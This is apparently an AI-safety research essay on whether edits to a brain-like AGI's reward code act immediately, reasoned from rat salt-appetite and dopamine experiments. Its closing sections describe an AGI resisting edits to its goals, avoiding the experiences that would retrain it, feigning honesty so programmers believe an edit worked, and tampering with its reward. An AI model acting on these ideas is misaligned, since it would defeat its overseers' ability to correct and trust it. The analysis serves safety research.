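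Rats whose lever had produced salt pressed about as much as rats whose lever had not, though they should have pressed more if they had been planning. Salt need did increase pressing, and it did so more in rats that had tasted more salt during training. The rats seem to have become excited because they were in a cage where they had tasted salt, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do there.

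Robinson and Berridge add that rats with a new salt appetite don't favour the action that would get them salt until they have tasted salt in that state. So with the same outcome and the same bodily need, the rats' response to a cue changes at once, but their choice of action changes only after they taste salt again. This makes it unlikely that salt is a special case in which all behaviour adjusts immediately.

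An edited AGI might show a similar split. If programmers made some outcome newly rewarding, the system could become more active wherever it had encountered that outcome before, without favouring the actions that led to it. Programmers who saw the extra activity might wrongly think the edit had changed the system's plans.

### Whether the rats had already learned it

Everything so far assumes that the rats had not already learned about needing salt, but Byrnes raises the possibility that they had. A rat may run slightly short of sodium now and then, and some of its food must taste faintly salty. From this, it might have learned that salty things are good when the body lacks salt. When the researchers induced a severe shortage, the critic could then have generalized from that learning to the lever. The lever's value would still change immediately, but the change would come from a stored value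 that the rat had learned for that state.

Earlier experience probably explains why thirsty rats adjusted immediately to weak sugar water, which tastes much like plain water. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so severe shortages are unlikely, but mild and brief ones are still possible.

The rats would have had to extend this lesson, though, from a trace of salt in their food to a solution three times as salty as the sea, which they had already found disgusting at least 50 times. In the thirst experiments, the rats did not even extend what they knew about plain water to strong sugar water.

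The lever-pressing experiments are also hard to explain this way. If ordinary life had taught the critic that salt is good during a shortage, a rat should be able to use that knowledge when it thinks of an action that produces salt. Yet rats had to taste salt in the new state before they favoured that action. The lesson might be too weak to affect anything but the most immediate expectations, so this evidence counts against Byrnes's alternative without excluding it. Byrnes doesn't think his alternative is the most likely explanation, but he considers it worth checking.

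One way to check would be to repeat the lever experiment with two groups of rats, one given several mild sodium shortages early in life and the other protected from any shortage. If learning from earlier shortages were responsible, the first group should be more attracted to the salt lever. This matters for reward edits because an AGI would have no earlier experience of the new code unless its programmers had introduced the edit gradually.

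### Dopamine responses to salt and to its cue

We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the brain's teaching signal also changes at once. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, measured brief bursts of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens as rats received a salt solution less than a third as strong as Robinson and Berridge's. Once the rats were short of sodium, their dopamine response to the taste of salt changed, even if they had never tasted salt in that state before.

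The response to a cue for salt developed only after the rats had repeatedly tasted salt when they needed it. Once learned, the response came and went with their salt balance.

TD learning would predict this result, because the reward for the outcome changes as soon as the body does, but the cue's value changes only through experience. The result is harder to reconcile with Robinson and Berridge's rats, which wanted the lever straight away. The lever's new appeal may not depend on these brief bursts of dopamine. The experiments also used different strengths of salt, and Robinson and Berridge's rats had learned about a sugar lever as well. Recording dopamine during the lever experiment would help settle the matter.

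If both results hold, a system could react to a cue in a new way before its critic had updated. This would limit how far an edit spread, because the steps leading up to the cue would keep their old values. An AGI might lose interest in the candy only when it saw the candy, like the planner that turned back at the shelf.

The evidence on the taste itself is more consistent. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, also found that a shortage of sodium changed how rats' dopamine neurons responded to the taste of salt.

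The change can also reverse suddenly. In a July 2026 preprint, *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues delivered salt solutions into the mouths of sodium-depleted rats. In some of the rats given a strong solution, the dopamine response eventually dropped, and interest in the salt fell sharply just afterward. This happened only after they had received about as much sodium as the depletion treatment normally makes a rat lose. A stored value that moved a tenth of the way toward its new level with each taste would have declined more gradually, so the sharp drop suggests that the body's current state directly controls the response. However, the rats were tasting the salt throughout, so the experiment can't show how they would have responded to a cue for it.

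Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, offer a formula for the reward itself. Their model gives each level of sodium a drive, D, which grows as the level moves away from its ideal. If H is the present level and K is the amount of sodium that a drink seems likely to add, then the reward is the expected fall in drive:

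r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the drive is the square of the distance from the ideal level. A rat 10 units short takes a drink that adds 2, so its drive falls from 100 to 64 and the reward is 36. A rat at its ideal level that takes the same drink overshoots by 2, so its drive rises from 0 to 4 and the reward is −4. The same taste can therefore be good or bad without any learning.

But the simulated rats choose what to drink using stored values, which they update after each drink. If the stored value of drinking salt is −4 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first drink with a reward of 36 raises it only to 0, ignoring a small penalty the model applies for the effort of drinking. The simulation matches how real rats choose between salt solutions during a test. However, under these equations alone, a rat would have to drink before it valued drinking more, so they don't explain why a lever became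 attractive before any salt arrived.

The model estimates K from taste because rats do. Sodium-depleted rats that have never tasted lithium chloride or ordinary salt will drink either one as readily, probably because both stimulate the same taste nerves. Lithium chloride does not relieve the sodium shortage, and experimenters inject it to make rats ill. The innate rule therefore responds to a signal that usually accompanies sodium, and it can be wrong. New reward code would have the same weakness. However quickly it took effect, it would act on the output of its sensors and predictors, which might differ from what the programmers had in mind.

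### Switching hunger on

Dopamine responses also change with hunger and thirst. *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, by Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, describes rats that chose between food and sugar solution after they had had their fill of one. Dopamine release fell for that reward. When the rats had filled up on food, release rose for the sugar solution. These changes were rapid and specific to each reward.

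But depriving or feeding an animal changes much of its body at once. Activating the neurons that signal hunger is closer to an edit, because it intervenes in the innate circuitry itself. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) activated AgRP neurons in mice. These cells in the hypothalamus become active when an animal lacks food and make it hungry.

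The mice first learned that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. After each tone, they had five seconds to poke their noses into the correct opening. Mice that had gone without food overnight earned the reward on 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. Thirsty mice earned it on 70% of water trials and 28% of food trials. Most of the dopamine neurons responded to both tones, but more strongly to the tone for whatever the mouse needed.

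The researchers then gave a separate group of mice a receptor that let a drug switch on their AgRP neurons. These mice had eaten freely and didn't need food. They earned the reward on 65% of food trials with the drug, compared with 22% without it. Their dopamine neurons also responded much more strongly to the food tone with the drug, as the table shows.

| Fed mice | Average peak response to the food tone | Average peak response to the water tone |
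|---|---|---|
| Hunger neurons not activated | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Hunger neurons activated | 6.1 | 1.5 |

The units express each cell's activity relative to its own usual variation. The small fall in the response to the water tone was not statistically reliable. The response to the food tone was stronger than in mice that had actually gone without food, so an artificial signal can push the system beyond its normal range.

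The study is a preprint, and only five mice were in the drug's behavioural test. As a guide to reward edits, it is limited mainly by how the mice were trained. They had learned the tones while short of both food and water, so they already knew what food was worth when they were hungry. Activating the hunger neurons could have brought back a value the critic had stored for that state, or it could have changed how the innate circuitry responded to the expectation of food. The recordings don't separate these possibilities. In either case, the researchers had changed only an input to the innate rules.

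Mice that had never eaten while hungry would make a better test, but it is hard to see how anyone could raise them, since a young mouse gets hungry and eats many times before it is old enough to train. Raising an animal that has never needed salt is much easier. The rats' first response to the salt lever therefore remains better evidence about an unfamiliar state than the effects of artificial hunger, even though those effects are stronger and more precise.

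## How reward code could recompute a cue's worth, and which edits would act at once

The rats' response to the salt lever depended on both a bodily need they had never felt before and a memory of what used to follow the lever. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could produce such a response. Each would let new reward code affect a different range of thoughts before the system had experienced any outcome under that code.

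### A factor for bodily need

One proposal keeps the stored value and adjusts it each time the cue appears. Zhang, Berridge and their co-authors set it out in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Incentive salience is their term for the magnet-like pull of a cue, which they also call "wanting". In TD learning, a cue's value is the reward expected now plus the discounted value of what comes next. The model lets a number called κ (kappa) change the first part:

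pull of the cue = f(r, κ) + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward the animal has learned to expect with the cue, and V(s′) is the stored value of the next situation. κ is always positive and depends on the state of the body. Each need has its own κ, so a shortage of salt can change the value of salt cues without affecting sugar cues. When κ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary TD value.

The function f has two versions. One multiplies r by κ, giving κr, and suits a food that becomes more attractive as hunger grows. It can't explain the salt lever, because κ is positive and so a negative r stays negative. The other version adds the logarithm of κ, giving r + log κ. In the simulations, the value of a cue for a nasty taste levels off at −1.3. The table shows the result of applying each version to that value, using natural logarithms.

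| κ | log κ | −1.3 × κ | −1.3 + log κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.26 | −2.91 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −2.60 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 1.39 | −5.20 | +0.09 |
| 5 | 1.61 | −6.50 | +0.31 |

With a κ of 5, multiplying by κ makes the cue five times as repulsive, while adding log κ makes it mildly attractive. With addition, the cue switches from repulsive to attractive when κ passes about 3.7, where log κ reaches 1.3.

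A negative κ would also change the sign, but it would reverse the order of the outcomes. Suppose a weak, a medium and a strong salt solution are worth −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 makes the strong solution, previously the worst, the best. Adding 4 to each makes them all attractive and keeps the weak one on top. Zhang and colleagues think real changes usually preserve the order. Programmers who wanted to make sweet tastes unrewarding could similarly multiply the old reward by −1, which would make the sweetest candy the worst, or subtract a fixed amount, which would leave it the least bad.

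Brain recordings don't settle which version is right. Tindell and colleagues used a sound as the salt cue. Rats can't approach or chew a sound, so approaching or chewing the cue can't have caused the neurons' new response to it. But a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, so the recordings can't show directly whether the cue's pull had been negative or zero beforehand.

### Nearby cues and earlier ones

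In this model, κ changes only the reward expected with the present cue, and the model still uses the stored value of everything after it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with rats that learned a sequence of two cues followed by sugar. The model assigns the sugar to the second cue. If the sugar is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the second cue has a value of 10 and the first a value of 9. Raising κ to 3 increases the second cue's value to 30 and leaves the first cue's at 9.

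Neurons in the ventral pallidum normally fired most to the first cue. The researchers gave some rats amphetamine, which increases dopamine activity, or tested them a month after a series of large doses that had made their dopamine systems more sensitive. The strongest firing shifted towards the second cue from that cue's first appearance. The team already had these recordings when it published the model, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

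If an edit worked like κ, it would change the pull of candy within reach but not the value of setting out across the room. The edited system could be drawn to something whenever it came into view and show no sign of this at other times. In related experiments, amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens made rats press much harder for sugar during sugar cues that lasted about 30 seconds. The extra pressing faded as soon as the cue ended, although the drug was still in the brain.

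Zhang and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why people with addictions can strongly crave a drug that they don't expect to enjoy and would prefer to avoid. An edit might create a similar conflict in an AGI, with a cue attracting the system while it still planned to pursue something else.

*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, which presents a model of the basal ganglia, also treats salt appetite as a case of bodily state modulating a learned association. It adds that even food an animal normally likes can have bad consequences if the animal eats too much, so a complete model would have to let the value of ordinary foods become negative too.

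### Predicting which outcome is coming

The κ formula gives the size of a change but doesn't explain how a brain would produce it. A TD value of −10 doesn't record whether it came from salt, an electric shock or a bitter taste, so a brain can't tell from the value alone that a need for salt should change it. Dayan and Berridge (2014) raise this problem in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, although Berridge had helped develop the κ model. They add that the formula requires the brain to separate the immediate reward from the stored total and to identify the situation that comes next, and a brain with all this information already has a model of its world.

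They propose that the cue calls up the identity of the outcome, and the brain then works out what that outcome is worth in the current bodily state, m. In simplified form:

V(s, m) = r(s, m) + γr(s′, m) + γ²r(s″, m) + …

The model predicts that situations s′ and s″ will follow, and r(s, m) is the reward for what occurs in situation s when the body is in state m. A change in m can alter every term, including distant ones. Dayan and Berridge regard the κ formula as a shortcut that recalculates only the first term of this sum and uses stored values for the rest.

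An edit would change the function r, so a system that calculated the full sum could start rejecting plans that lead to candy next week as well as candy within reach.

Knowing the outcome's identity doesn't provide its new value, though. The rats' memories of intense salt were all unpleasant, so they couldn't have learned from memory that it would now taste good. Some mechanism had to produce a value for salt in a bodily state in which they had never tasted it. Dayan and Berridge accept that nobody had worked out a full algorithm for this. An AGI could avoid the difficulty if its planner ran the reward code on predicted outcomes.

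The mechanism may be simple. In 1982, Wirsig and Grill found that rats whose neocortex had been removed could still revalue what they had learned when they developed a salt appetite, so revaluation doesn't require elaborate planning in the cortex, at least for salt. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the cue may reactivate some of the sensory circuits that respond to the outcome, an idea that goes back to Pavlov. Pigeons show something like this when they peck one way at a key that signals food and another way at a key that signals water.

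### When a prediction loses its detail

Dayan and Berridge also suggest that long training can cause "defocusing", a blurring of the predicted outcome. After many meals, a cue might bring to mind "tasty food" instead of a particular food. The animal could then keep responding to the cue after that particular food has lost its value. This would look like a habit, even though the animal was still predicting an outcome.

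They think this could explain a 2004 experiment by Peter Holland. After rats had trained extensively and one food had been devalued, a cue for that food still made them work harder at the action that had earned it, but it made them put their heads into the food dish less often. The rats may have predicted the food in detail at the dish but only vaguely when working for it. Stored values could also have kept the rats working, so Holland's results don't require this explanation.

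Defocusing would make an edit miss its target, because a rule that penalised candy would have no effect on a thought that called up only "something nice to eat". The programmers could instead penalise anything nice to eat, but that rule would also apply to food they didn't want to discourage.

The account still has to explain why rats must often re-taste an outcome before they change their actions, when a cue's worth can change without re-tasting. Daw and colleagues suggested that the planning system calculates the new value immediately, but its estimate is uncertain because the bodily state is unfamiliar. The habit system's stored value doesn't have this uncertainty, so the habit system stays in control until re-tasting makes the planning system's estimate more reliable. A reaction to a cue might involve less uncertainty, since it doesn't depend on whether an action will work.

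If Daw and colleagues are right, programmers might get a faster response to an edit by making the system rely more on its planner. That would not help if the planner had no way to calculate the new value, so they would have to find out whether the planner could do this.

### Byrnes's two pathways

Byrnes explains the same results in terms of which signals reach the innate rules. In his account, a change in bodily state can alter behaviour through either of two pathways.

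One way to recompute a cue's worth is through the critic. Hunger and thirst are among the critic's inputs, so a rat that has drunk sugar water while thirsty can learn to value it in that state. When the rat is thirsty again and thinks of pressing a lever for sugar water, the critic gives the thought a high score. The score changes immediately with the rat's state, but it depends on past experience.

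The other pathway leaves the predictors' output unchanged. At the salt lever, the innate circuitry receives a visceral prediction of salty taste whether or not the rat needs salt. A hard-wired rule combines this prediction with the rat's sodium level and produces positive valence if the rat needs salt and negative valence if it doesn't.

Byrnes uses this to explain why the thirsty rats behaved so differently. Their innate wiring made sugar water especially rewarding during thirst, and their world model predicted that the lever would deliver it. But the prediction stayed in the learned part of the brain and never reached the innate rule as a visceral prediction, so nothing combined the two facts.

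An edit can't act through the critic at first, because the new code doesn't change the critic's inputs and the critic has never learned from the new code's output. Programmers could prepare for an edit by training the system under several versions of the reward code, with an extra input that identifies the version in use. Switching to a familiar version might then change the critic's estimates at once. This is an inference from how rats learn separate values for separate states. The method would help much less with a version that the programmers hadn't thought of during training.

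The pathway through the innate rules could work immediately, but only if the new rule receives a prediction that identifies the outcome. Dayan and Berridge's account has the same requirement. If the salt lever triggered only a prediction of disgust, any rule that used this prediction to make salt attractive would make rotten food attractive too.

### How far ahead visceral predictions reach

To illustrate how visceral predictions fade with delay and distraction, Byrnes imagines a person whose crush walks in and asks them out. The person's heart races, and the thought also has strongly positive valence. In a second version, the crush first wants the person to get a proper job, and two months later the person is spell-checking a cover letter. The valence has spread back to this dull task, or they wouldn't be doing it, but their heart doesn't race while they do it.

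Some of the support comes from animal training. Animals learn much worse when even a few seconds separate the end of a cue from its outcome, which is why pet trainers use a clicker to mark the exact moment of a correct action. The salt arrived just as its lever withdrew, so there was no such gap, whereas the thirsty rats had to go and get their drink after pressing.

Byrnes also points to brain anatomy, estimating that in rodents the critic takes up perhaps 20% of the extended striatum and each visceral predictor a tiny fraction of 1%. A small predictor may recognise only the obvious signs of an approaching event. This evidence is suggestive at best, since we can't infer from a region's size how far ahead it predicts.

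In the candy example, suppose the new rule gives predicted sweet tastes a valence of −10, while the critic's old estimate is +10 for every thought that leads to candy. Let w be the share of the valence that the new rule controls. This share grows with the strength of the visceral prediction, and the critic's estimate supplies the rest. The values of w in the table are invented.

| Thought | w | Critic's estimate | Valence right after the edit |
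|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the candy | 0.9 | +10 | −8 |
| Walking to the shelf | 0.3 | +10 | +4 |
| Planning to buy candy next week | 0 | +10 | +10 |

The system would refuse the candy in front of it but still walk to the shelf and plan to buy more. The edit turns the system against a thought only when w is above one half.

In January 2026, Byrnes qualified this claim for humans because of Dickinson's watermelon, but he still held that the critic's predictions reach further than visceral ones. He offered two possible explanations for the longer-range visceral predictions. The brain may have several nausea predictors, in the amygdala and the insula, and the ones that respond only to strong signs may train others that respond to weak ones. Alternatively, the predictors may first learn from signals that only a real object can produce, such as smells, and later from signals that imagination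 can also produce.

In both explanations, the long-range prediction appears only after a new experience. But Dickinson's prediction of nausea was less than a day old, whereas a mature AGI would have been predicting sweet tastes for years. If practice extends a prediction's range, an edit that reused an old prediction might change distant plans immediately. Byrnes doesn't make this argument, and it fails if visceral predictors stay short-range however much training they get. An AGI's designers could also try to extend the range by giving the predictors more capacity or training them on events further in the future.

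### Which edits would act at once

The immediate effect of an edit should therefore depend on which signals the new rule reads. The table sorts edits by those signals. This sorting is inferred from Byrnes's model and the animal experiments, and nobody has tested it in a brain-like AGI.

| Type of edit | Example | Likely effect before any new outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses a rule that reads an existing prediction | A predicted sweet taste now gives negative valence | Immediate for thoughts that trigger the prediction strongly |
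| Adds a rule that reads an existing prediction | A predicted loud noise, which used to affect only the microphone, now gives negative valence | Immediate if the prediction is accurate enough for its new use |
| Adds a rule that needs a prediction nobody has trained | A plan to deceive someone now gives negative valence | None until the programmers supply a predictor |
| Changes a rule that reads only sensed events | A customer complaint gives negative valence when it arrives | None until a complaint arrives |

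Reversing a rule is the most promising case because the predictor exists, its signal already reaches the reward code, and the old rule shows that the signal can influence valence. But the new rule must outweigh the critic. If the critic valued a thought at +200, a penalty of 10 with a w of 0.9 would leave its valence at +11.

A household robot might learn to predict loud noises so that it can turn down its microphone in time, even though its reward code has never used these predictions. If the programmers then add a rule that penalises predicted noise, vacuuming at night could lose its appeal the next time the robot thinks of it. Byrnes gives a biological parallel in which an animal that has never mated thinks of mating. The thought triggers visceral predictions, innate rules respond with positive valence, and the animal acts even though it has never been rewarded for doing so.

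However, a predictor that was accurate enough for its old use may be too crude for the new one. Turning down a microphone by mistake does little harm, so it may not have mattered if the robot's predictor reacted to every thought of the kitchen. Once the same prediction affects valence, the robot could start to avoid the kitchen altogether.

Before installing a penalty on deception, the programmers might train the missing predictor on labelled examples, without the system having to deceive anyone. The edit would then be much like the one for loud noises, provided the predictor also worked on the system's own plans.

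A rule that reads only complaints has no effect until one arrives. The critic would then learn from the resulting reward by TD updates, and its value estimates for earlier steps would change more slowly. Programmers could move such a rule into the second row of the table by training a predictor of complaints and having the reward code read its forecasts.

Even an immediate effect can make the wrong thought more appealing. According to Byrnes, the salt-deprived rats pressed levers indiscriminately because the cage triggered a weak expectation of salt, and their innate circuitry gave positive valence to whatever they were thinking of doing. Similarly, if programmers made sweet tastes more rewarding, a robot thinking of washing the dishes might become keener to do so because the kitchen triggered a weak expectation of sweets.

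### Overriding a stored value and rewriting it

When a new rule changes the valence of a thought, the critic's old estimate may remain intact. Zhang and colleagues intended their model to work this way, with a "firewall" between motivation and learning that lets bodily needs change a cue's pull without corrupting what the animal has learned about it. This is useful for temporary needs, because a rat that has recovered from a salt shortage should go back to avoiding intense salt.

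A firewall would be a weakness in an edit that programmers want to be permanent. The system would refuse candy only while it predicted a sweet taste. If it met candy in an unfamiliar wrapper and failed to predict sweetness, it would act on the critic's estimate of +10 instead. The same would happen if a later edit accidentally removed the new rule.

Byrnes's model has no such firewall, because the valence that acts on a thought also trains the critic. The recomputed value could therefore rewrite the stored one without any candy:

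1. The system thinks of reaching for the candy, and the thought triggers a prediction of a sweet taste.
2. The new rule responds, and the valence comes out at −8, as in the earlier table.
3. The critic had estimated +10, so its error is −18. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate falls to 8.2.
4. The next time the thought occurs, the new rule applies again and the estimate falls further.

If w stays at 0.9, the critic's estimate turns negative after eight such thoughts, compared with seven actual tastes in the first worked example. Walking to the shelf has a w of only 0.3, but its valence would turn negative after 12 thoughts, even if other thoughts contributed nothing. The plan to buy candy next week has a w of zero, so the new rule would never correct its valence directly. TD updates could still change it if thinking about the plan led to thoughts of eating, or if the critic treated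 the two thoughts as similar.

The process could stall because, once the thought of eating candy has negative valence, the system drops it and may seldom return to it. Dayan and Berridge mention a proposal that expecting punishment makes people stop exploring a branch of possible futures. If the system stopped before imagining the candy, its plan to go shopping would keep its old value. The process could also stall because the visceral predictor is still learning. If it keeps predicting a sweet taste that never comes, its predictions may weaken before the critic has finished changing.

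Training on predictions carries risks that training on outcomes doesn't. If a deception predictor wrongly reacted to honest but awkward reports, the critic would learn to assign a low value to writing them. The error would persist unless the predictor received better information. The free-floating valence in Byrnes's explanation of the rats would cause a similar problem, since the critic might raise the value of washing the dishes just because the kitchen had triggered a prediction of sweets.

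The evidence on whether brains rewrite values like this is mixed. Dayan and Berridge suggest that predictions from a world model might train stored values, during rest and sleep or while an animal is acting. They think dopamine neurons could carry the recomputed value in this training. But Cone and colleagues found that the dopamine response to a salt cue developed only with repeated tasting, which counts against rapid rewriting, at least through brief bursts of dopamine.

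The salt lever experiment is weak evidence on whether recomputed values rewrite stored ones, because the rats tasted salt while they needed it, before the researchers tested whether their avoidance had returned. Any lasting change could have come from that taste. A cleaner experiment would first teach two groups of rats to avoid the lever. One group would then see the lever many times without receiving salt while short of it, and the other would see it equally often without receiving salt while their salt levels were normal. The researchers would then test both groups at normal salt levels. If recomputed values rewrite stored ones, the first group should avoid the lever less than the second.

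### A new need and a new rule

One objection to comparing salt appetite with an edit to reward code is that the drugs didn't change the rats' innate rules. The rats' genome already contained a rule that favours salt during a shortage, whereas the edited reward code would be new.

The difference may matter less to the learned parts of the system than it first seems. We can write valence as a function of two inputs:

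valence = F(predictions, bodily state)

The salt experiments changed the rats' bodily state, while an edit changes F. If both change the valence of the same prediction from −10 to +10, the parts that receive the valence get the same signal. A strong salty taste had never before given the rats positive valence, yet they approached the lever. So an innate rule can give a learned prediction a new valence, and the animal can act on it without practice.

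The thirst experiments also weaken the objection. The innate rules that reward drinking during thirst were as old as the rule for salt, and the rats had used them all their lives. Yet those rats did not favour the action that earned sugar water until they had drunk it while thirsty, so an old rule was not enough to change their actions immediately. On Byrnes's account, a prediction reached the rule in the salt rats but not in the thirsty rats, and either could be true of an edited rule.

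The inference is weaker for an edit, however, because evolution had a long time to fit the salt rule to the signals it reads and to make it strong enough to outweigh a learned aversion. A new rule might read the wrong signal or have too little effect. Besides switching on the salt rule, a salt shortage releases hormones that act on the dopamine system, and the animal may feel the need for salt and start to notice anything connected with it. An edit would bring no such feeling, so the system might have no prompt to think about the outcome whose value had changed.

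The argument from salt is therefore strongest for an edit that reverses an existing rule, because the predictor and its connection are already in place. For a new rule on an existing prediction, it shows only that the mechanism is possible. It gives no reason to expect an immediate effect from a rule about deception that lacks a predictor, or from a rule that takes effect only after a complaint arrives.

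Programmers could check some of an edit's immediate effects before making it. They could record the visceral predictions and the critic's estimates while the system considered its usual plans, then run the new code on the recording to see which plans would have changed from positive to negative. The check would cover only the thoughts that came up during the recording, and only the edit's effects before the critic learned from the new valence.

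## Whether the agent's own choices could stop an edit from taking effect

The rats in the salt experiments did not know that researchers had changed their appetite. A capable AGI might know that its programmers planned to edit its reward code, and might be able to predict how it would behave after the edit. Its choices could then affect whether the edit happens and whether its stored values ever change to match the new code.

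### Judging an edit by the values it would replace

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees a programmer open her laptop to give it a different goal. The AGI first considers letting her. Its world model predicts that it will then stop looking for a cure, so the system grades the thought poorly and drops it. Next it considers preventing the change. A cure remains likely in that case, so the system keeps the thought. This can happen without any innate drive for self-preservation, as long as the AGI wants the cure and sees that the edit makes one less likely.

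Suppose, in the candy example, that the system expects to eat 100 more pieces, each with a stored value of +10. If the programmers change the reward for candy to −10, the system will eat about seven more pieces before the stored value turns negative. By its present values, the future is worth 1,000 without the edit and about 70 with it, so preventing the edit looks worthwhile if doing so sacrifices less than about 930 in value. The comparison leaves out the edited system's preference for avoiding candy, because the critic has never learned from the new code.

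*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an idealised agent never changes its utility function, the rule by which it rates possible futures, if it changes itself only when the change scores strictly higher by its present standards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that this result holds only if the agent can predict the effects of a change and judges them by its present utility function. An agent unaware that it can modify itself may do so by accident. Both papers concern agents that change themselves, but an agent could make the same comparison when programmers propose the change.

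Byrnes adds that the agent must care about the future, especially weeks or months ahead. A system that cared only about how it was doing its present task would have little reason to protect its later goals. People care about both, and he thinks a brain-like AGI could too. He doesn't expect developers to leave out long-range goals altogether, because a system without them would achieve little and a less cautious competitor would overtake it.

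A reader of Byrnes's series pointed out that the system would welcome edits that helped it reach its existing goals. For example, a system that wants to invent a better solar cell might want its curiosity drive turned off, because it could regard curiosity as a distraction. The system would most strongly oppose edits that remove a motivation it acts on. These are the edits programmers would most need if that motivation were dangerous.

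Researchers already edit reward functions to correct agents' behavior. When an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by driving in circles, its designers could change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this method to keep working until agents plan well enough to anticipate the next edit and work around it, much as someone who suspects the cafeteria will be closed brings lunch.

### Knowing about the edit

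In Byrnes's account, understanding the new code would not by itself make an AGI want what the code rewards, because the critic learns from rewards that arrive, not from the world model's beliefs about them. Byrnes, for example, has never taken cocaine and is confident that it would give him intense feelings, yet he is more or less indifferent to the thought of taking it. People become addicted by using cocaine, not by reading about it. An AGI could likewise know that asking for permission now earns +10 and still give the thought of asking a low grade.

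An AGI that understood the programmers' reasons for an edit might still resist it. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens tell us that they created humans and meant us to eat our children. We could understand what they had intended and still refuse to let them correct their mistake.

The reader who commented on Byrnes's series also asked whether an AGI might fail to resist an edit because its critic, never having experienced one, couldn't grade it as bad. The reader argued that the critic doesn't need that experience, since an AI playing a video game will avoid a powerful enemy it has never met if it values winning and predicts that the enemy would make it lose. Byrnes agreed that an AGI with preferences about the future would want to control its own reward settings, other things being equal. So knowing about an edit can give the AGI a reason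 to oppose it, based on outcomes the critic already values, without making the newly rewarded thing attractive.

A system that valued reward itself would be an exception, because it would want whatever the code rewarded as soon as it learned of the change. Programmers could redirect it easily, but it would also have a reason to rewrite the code so that reward was easier to get. Byrnes thinks almost everyone has a weak desire of this kind, in that they want to feel good, alongside other things they care about.

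### Avoiding the experience that would retrain it

Someone who knows how addictive cocaine is may refuse to try it even once. They may expect to like it so much that they would neglect their work and family, and they judge that future by what they care about now. For the same reason, an AGI could refuse the experiences that would teach it new values.

Any learner tends to avoid things with a low stored value, though random exploration can eventually correct this. A system that predicted the result could go further and rule out even the first taste, including of something it had never disliked.

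Avoidance would protect some old values better than others. If the programmers reward asking for permission, a system that never asks gives up nothing it wants. But if they make candy unrewarding, a system that wants candy can keep wanting it only by never eating any, so it goes without the thing it wants. Deception is an intermediate case, because a system could keep its willingness to deceive by staying honest whenever little was at stake. The programmers might then take this honesty as a sign that the edit had worked.

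Some edits would be harder to avoid. If just thinking of an outcome can retrain the critic, as it could with candy, the system would have to avoid the thought as well as the outcome. Byrnes believes that people can't directly control what their brains learn to value but can influence it indirectly to some extent, just as they can make themselves cry by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. An AGI with access to its own software might have much more control.

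### Planning as if the code will stay the same

The agent discussed so far judges the future by values it learned from the old code. Programmers could instead build an agent that judges plans with whatever reward code it has at the time. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask whether such an agent would let people change the code.

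In one test case, an agent in a small grid can push two rocks and a diamond into a goal area. The agent's code mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. A user corrects the code if the agent walks past the user, and the agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares.

A standard reinforcement learning agent scores each future moment by the code that will apply at that moment:

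R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + …

Here Sₜ is the state of the grid at step t, and Θₜ is the reward code at that step. This agent does best by changing the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, then collecting everything. The alternative is to score every future moment by the code the agent has now, Θₖ:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Changing the code no longer raises the score directly, but it can still affect the score indirectly, because the code in place later will determine what the agent does then. Whether the agent resists an edit depends on whether it considers this indirect effect when it plans.

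The table compares two agents that both use their current code. Each score is the reward per step once the agent has finished moving things. The scores follow from the grid's two rocks and one diamond, counting +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for the diamond.

| What the agent assumes about its later choices | Score for avoiding the user | Score for passing the user | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
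| It will follow the corrected code | +2 | −1 | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| It will go on following its present code | +2 | +2 | Doesn't avoid the user, and gathers the diamond after the correction |

The first agent predicts that a correction would lead it to bring in the diamond and not the rocks, which its present code scores at −1. The second expects to gather rocks either way, so it has no reason to avoid the user. Its expectation is wrong, because after the correction it replans with the new code and pursues the diamond. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the second kind of agent has no incentive to influence its reward code.

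An agent that evaluates plans with its current code may therefore adopt an edit without resisting, but only if it also ignores how the edit will change its later choices. Such an agent wouldn't protect its code from accidents either, and it might waste effort pushing rocks into the goal area and then pulling them out again. The result also assumes that the code affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people would trust a system more after seeing a change in its code, the system could have a reason to seek that change.

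A brain-like AGI probably wouldn't ignore future changes to itself by default. Its world model learns to predict whatever it encounters, which could include its own behaviour after earlier edits. To make it ignore such changes, the programmers would have to keep this knowledge out of its planning. Even if the system let them make the edit, its long-term plans could still follow the critic's old estimates for some time.

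Everitt and colleagues describe another kind of agent that would seek correction. It treats information from the user as evidence about what the user wants, so it goes to the user as soon as possible. However, it may ignore a correction that it judges uninformative, or press people for answers in ways they would object to. Byrnes thinks it is probably good to aim for an AGI that wants people to stay informed and able to turn it off, but he regards installing any particular motivation as messy.

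### Learning to avoid intervention without foresight

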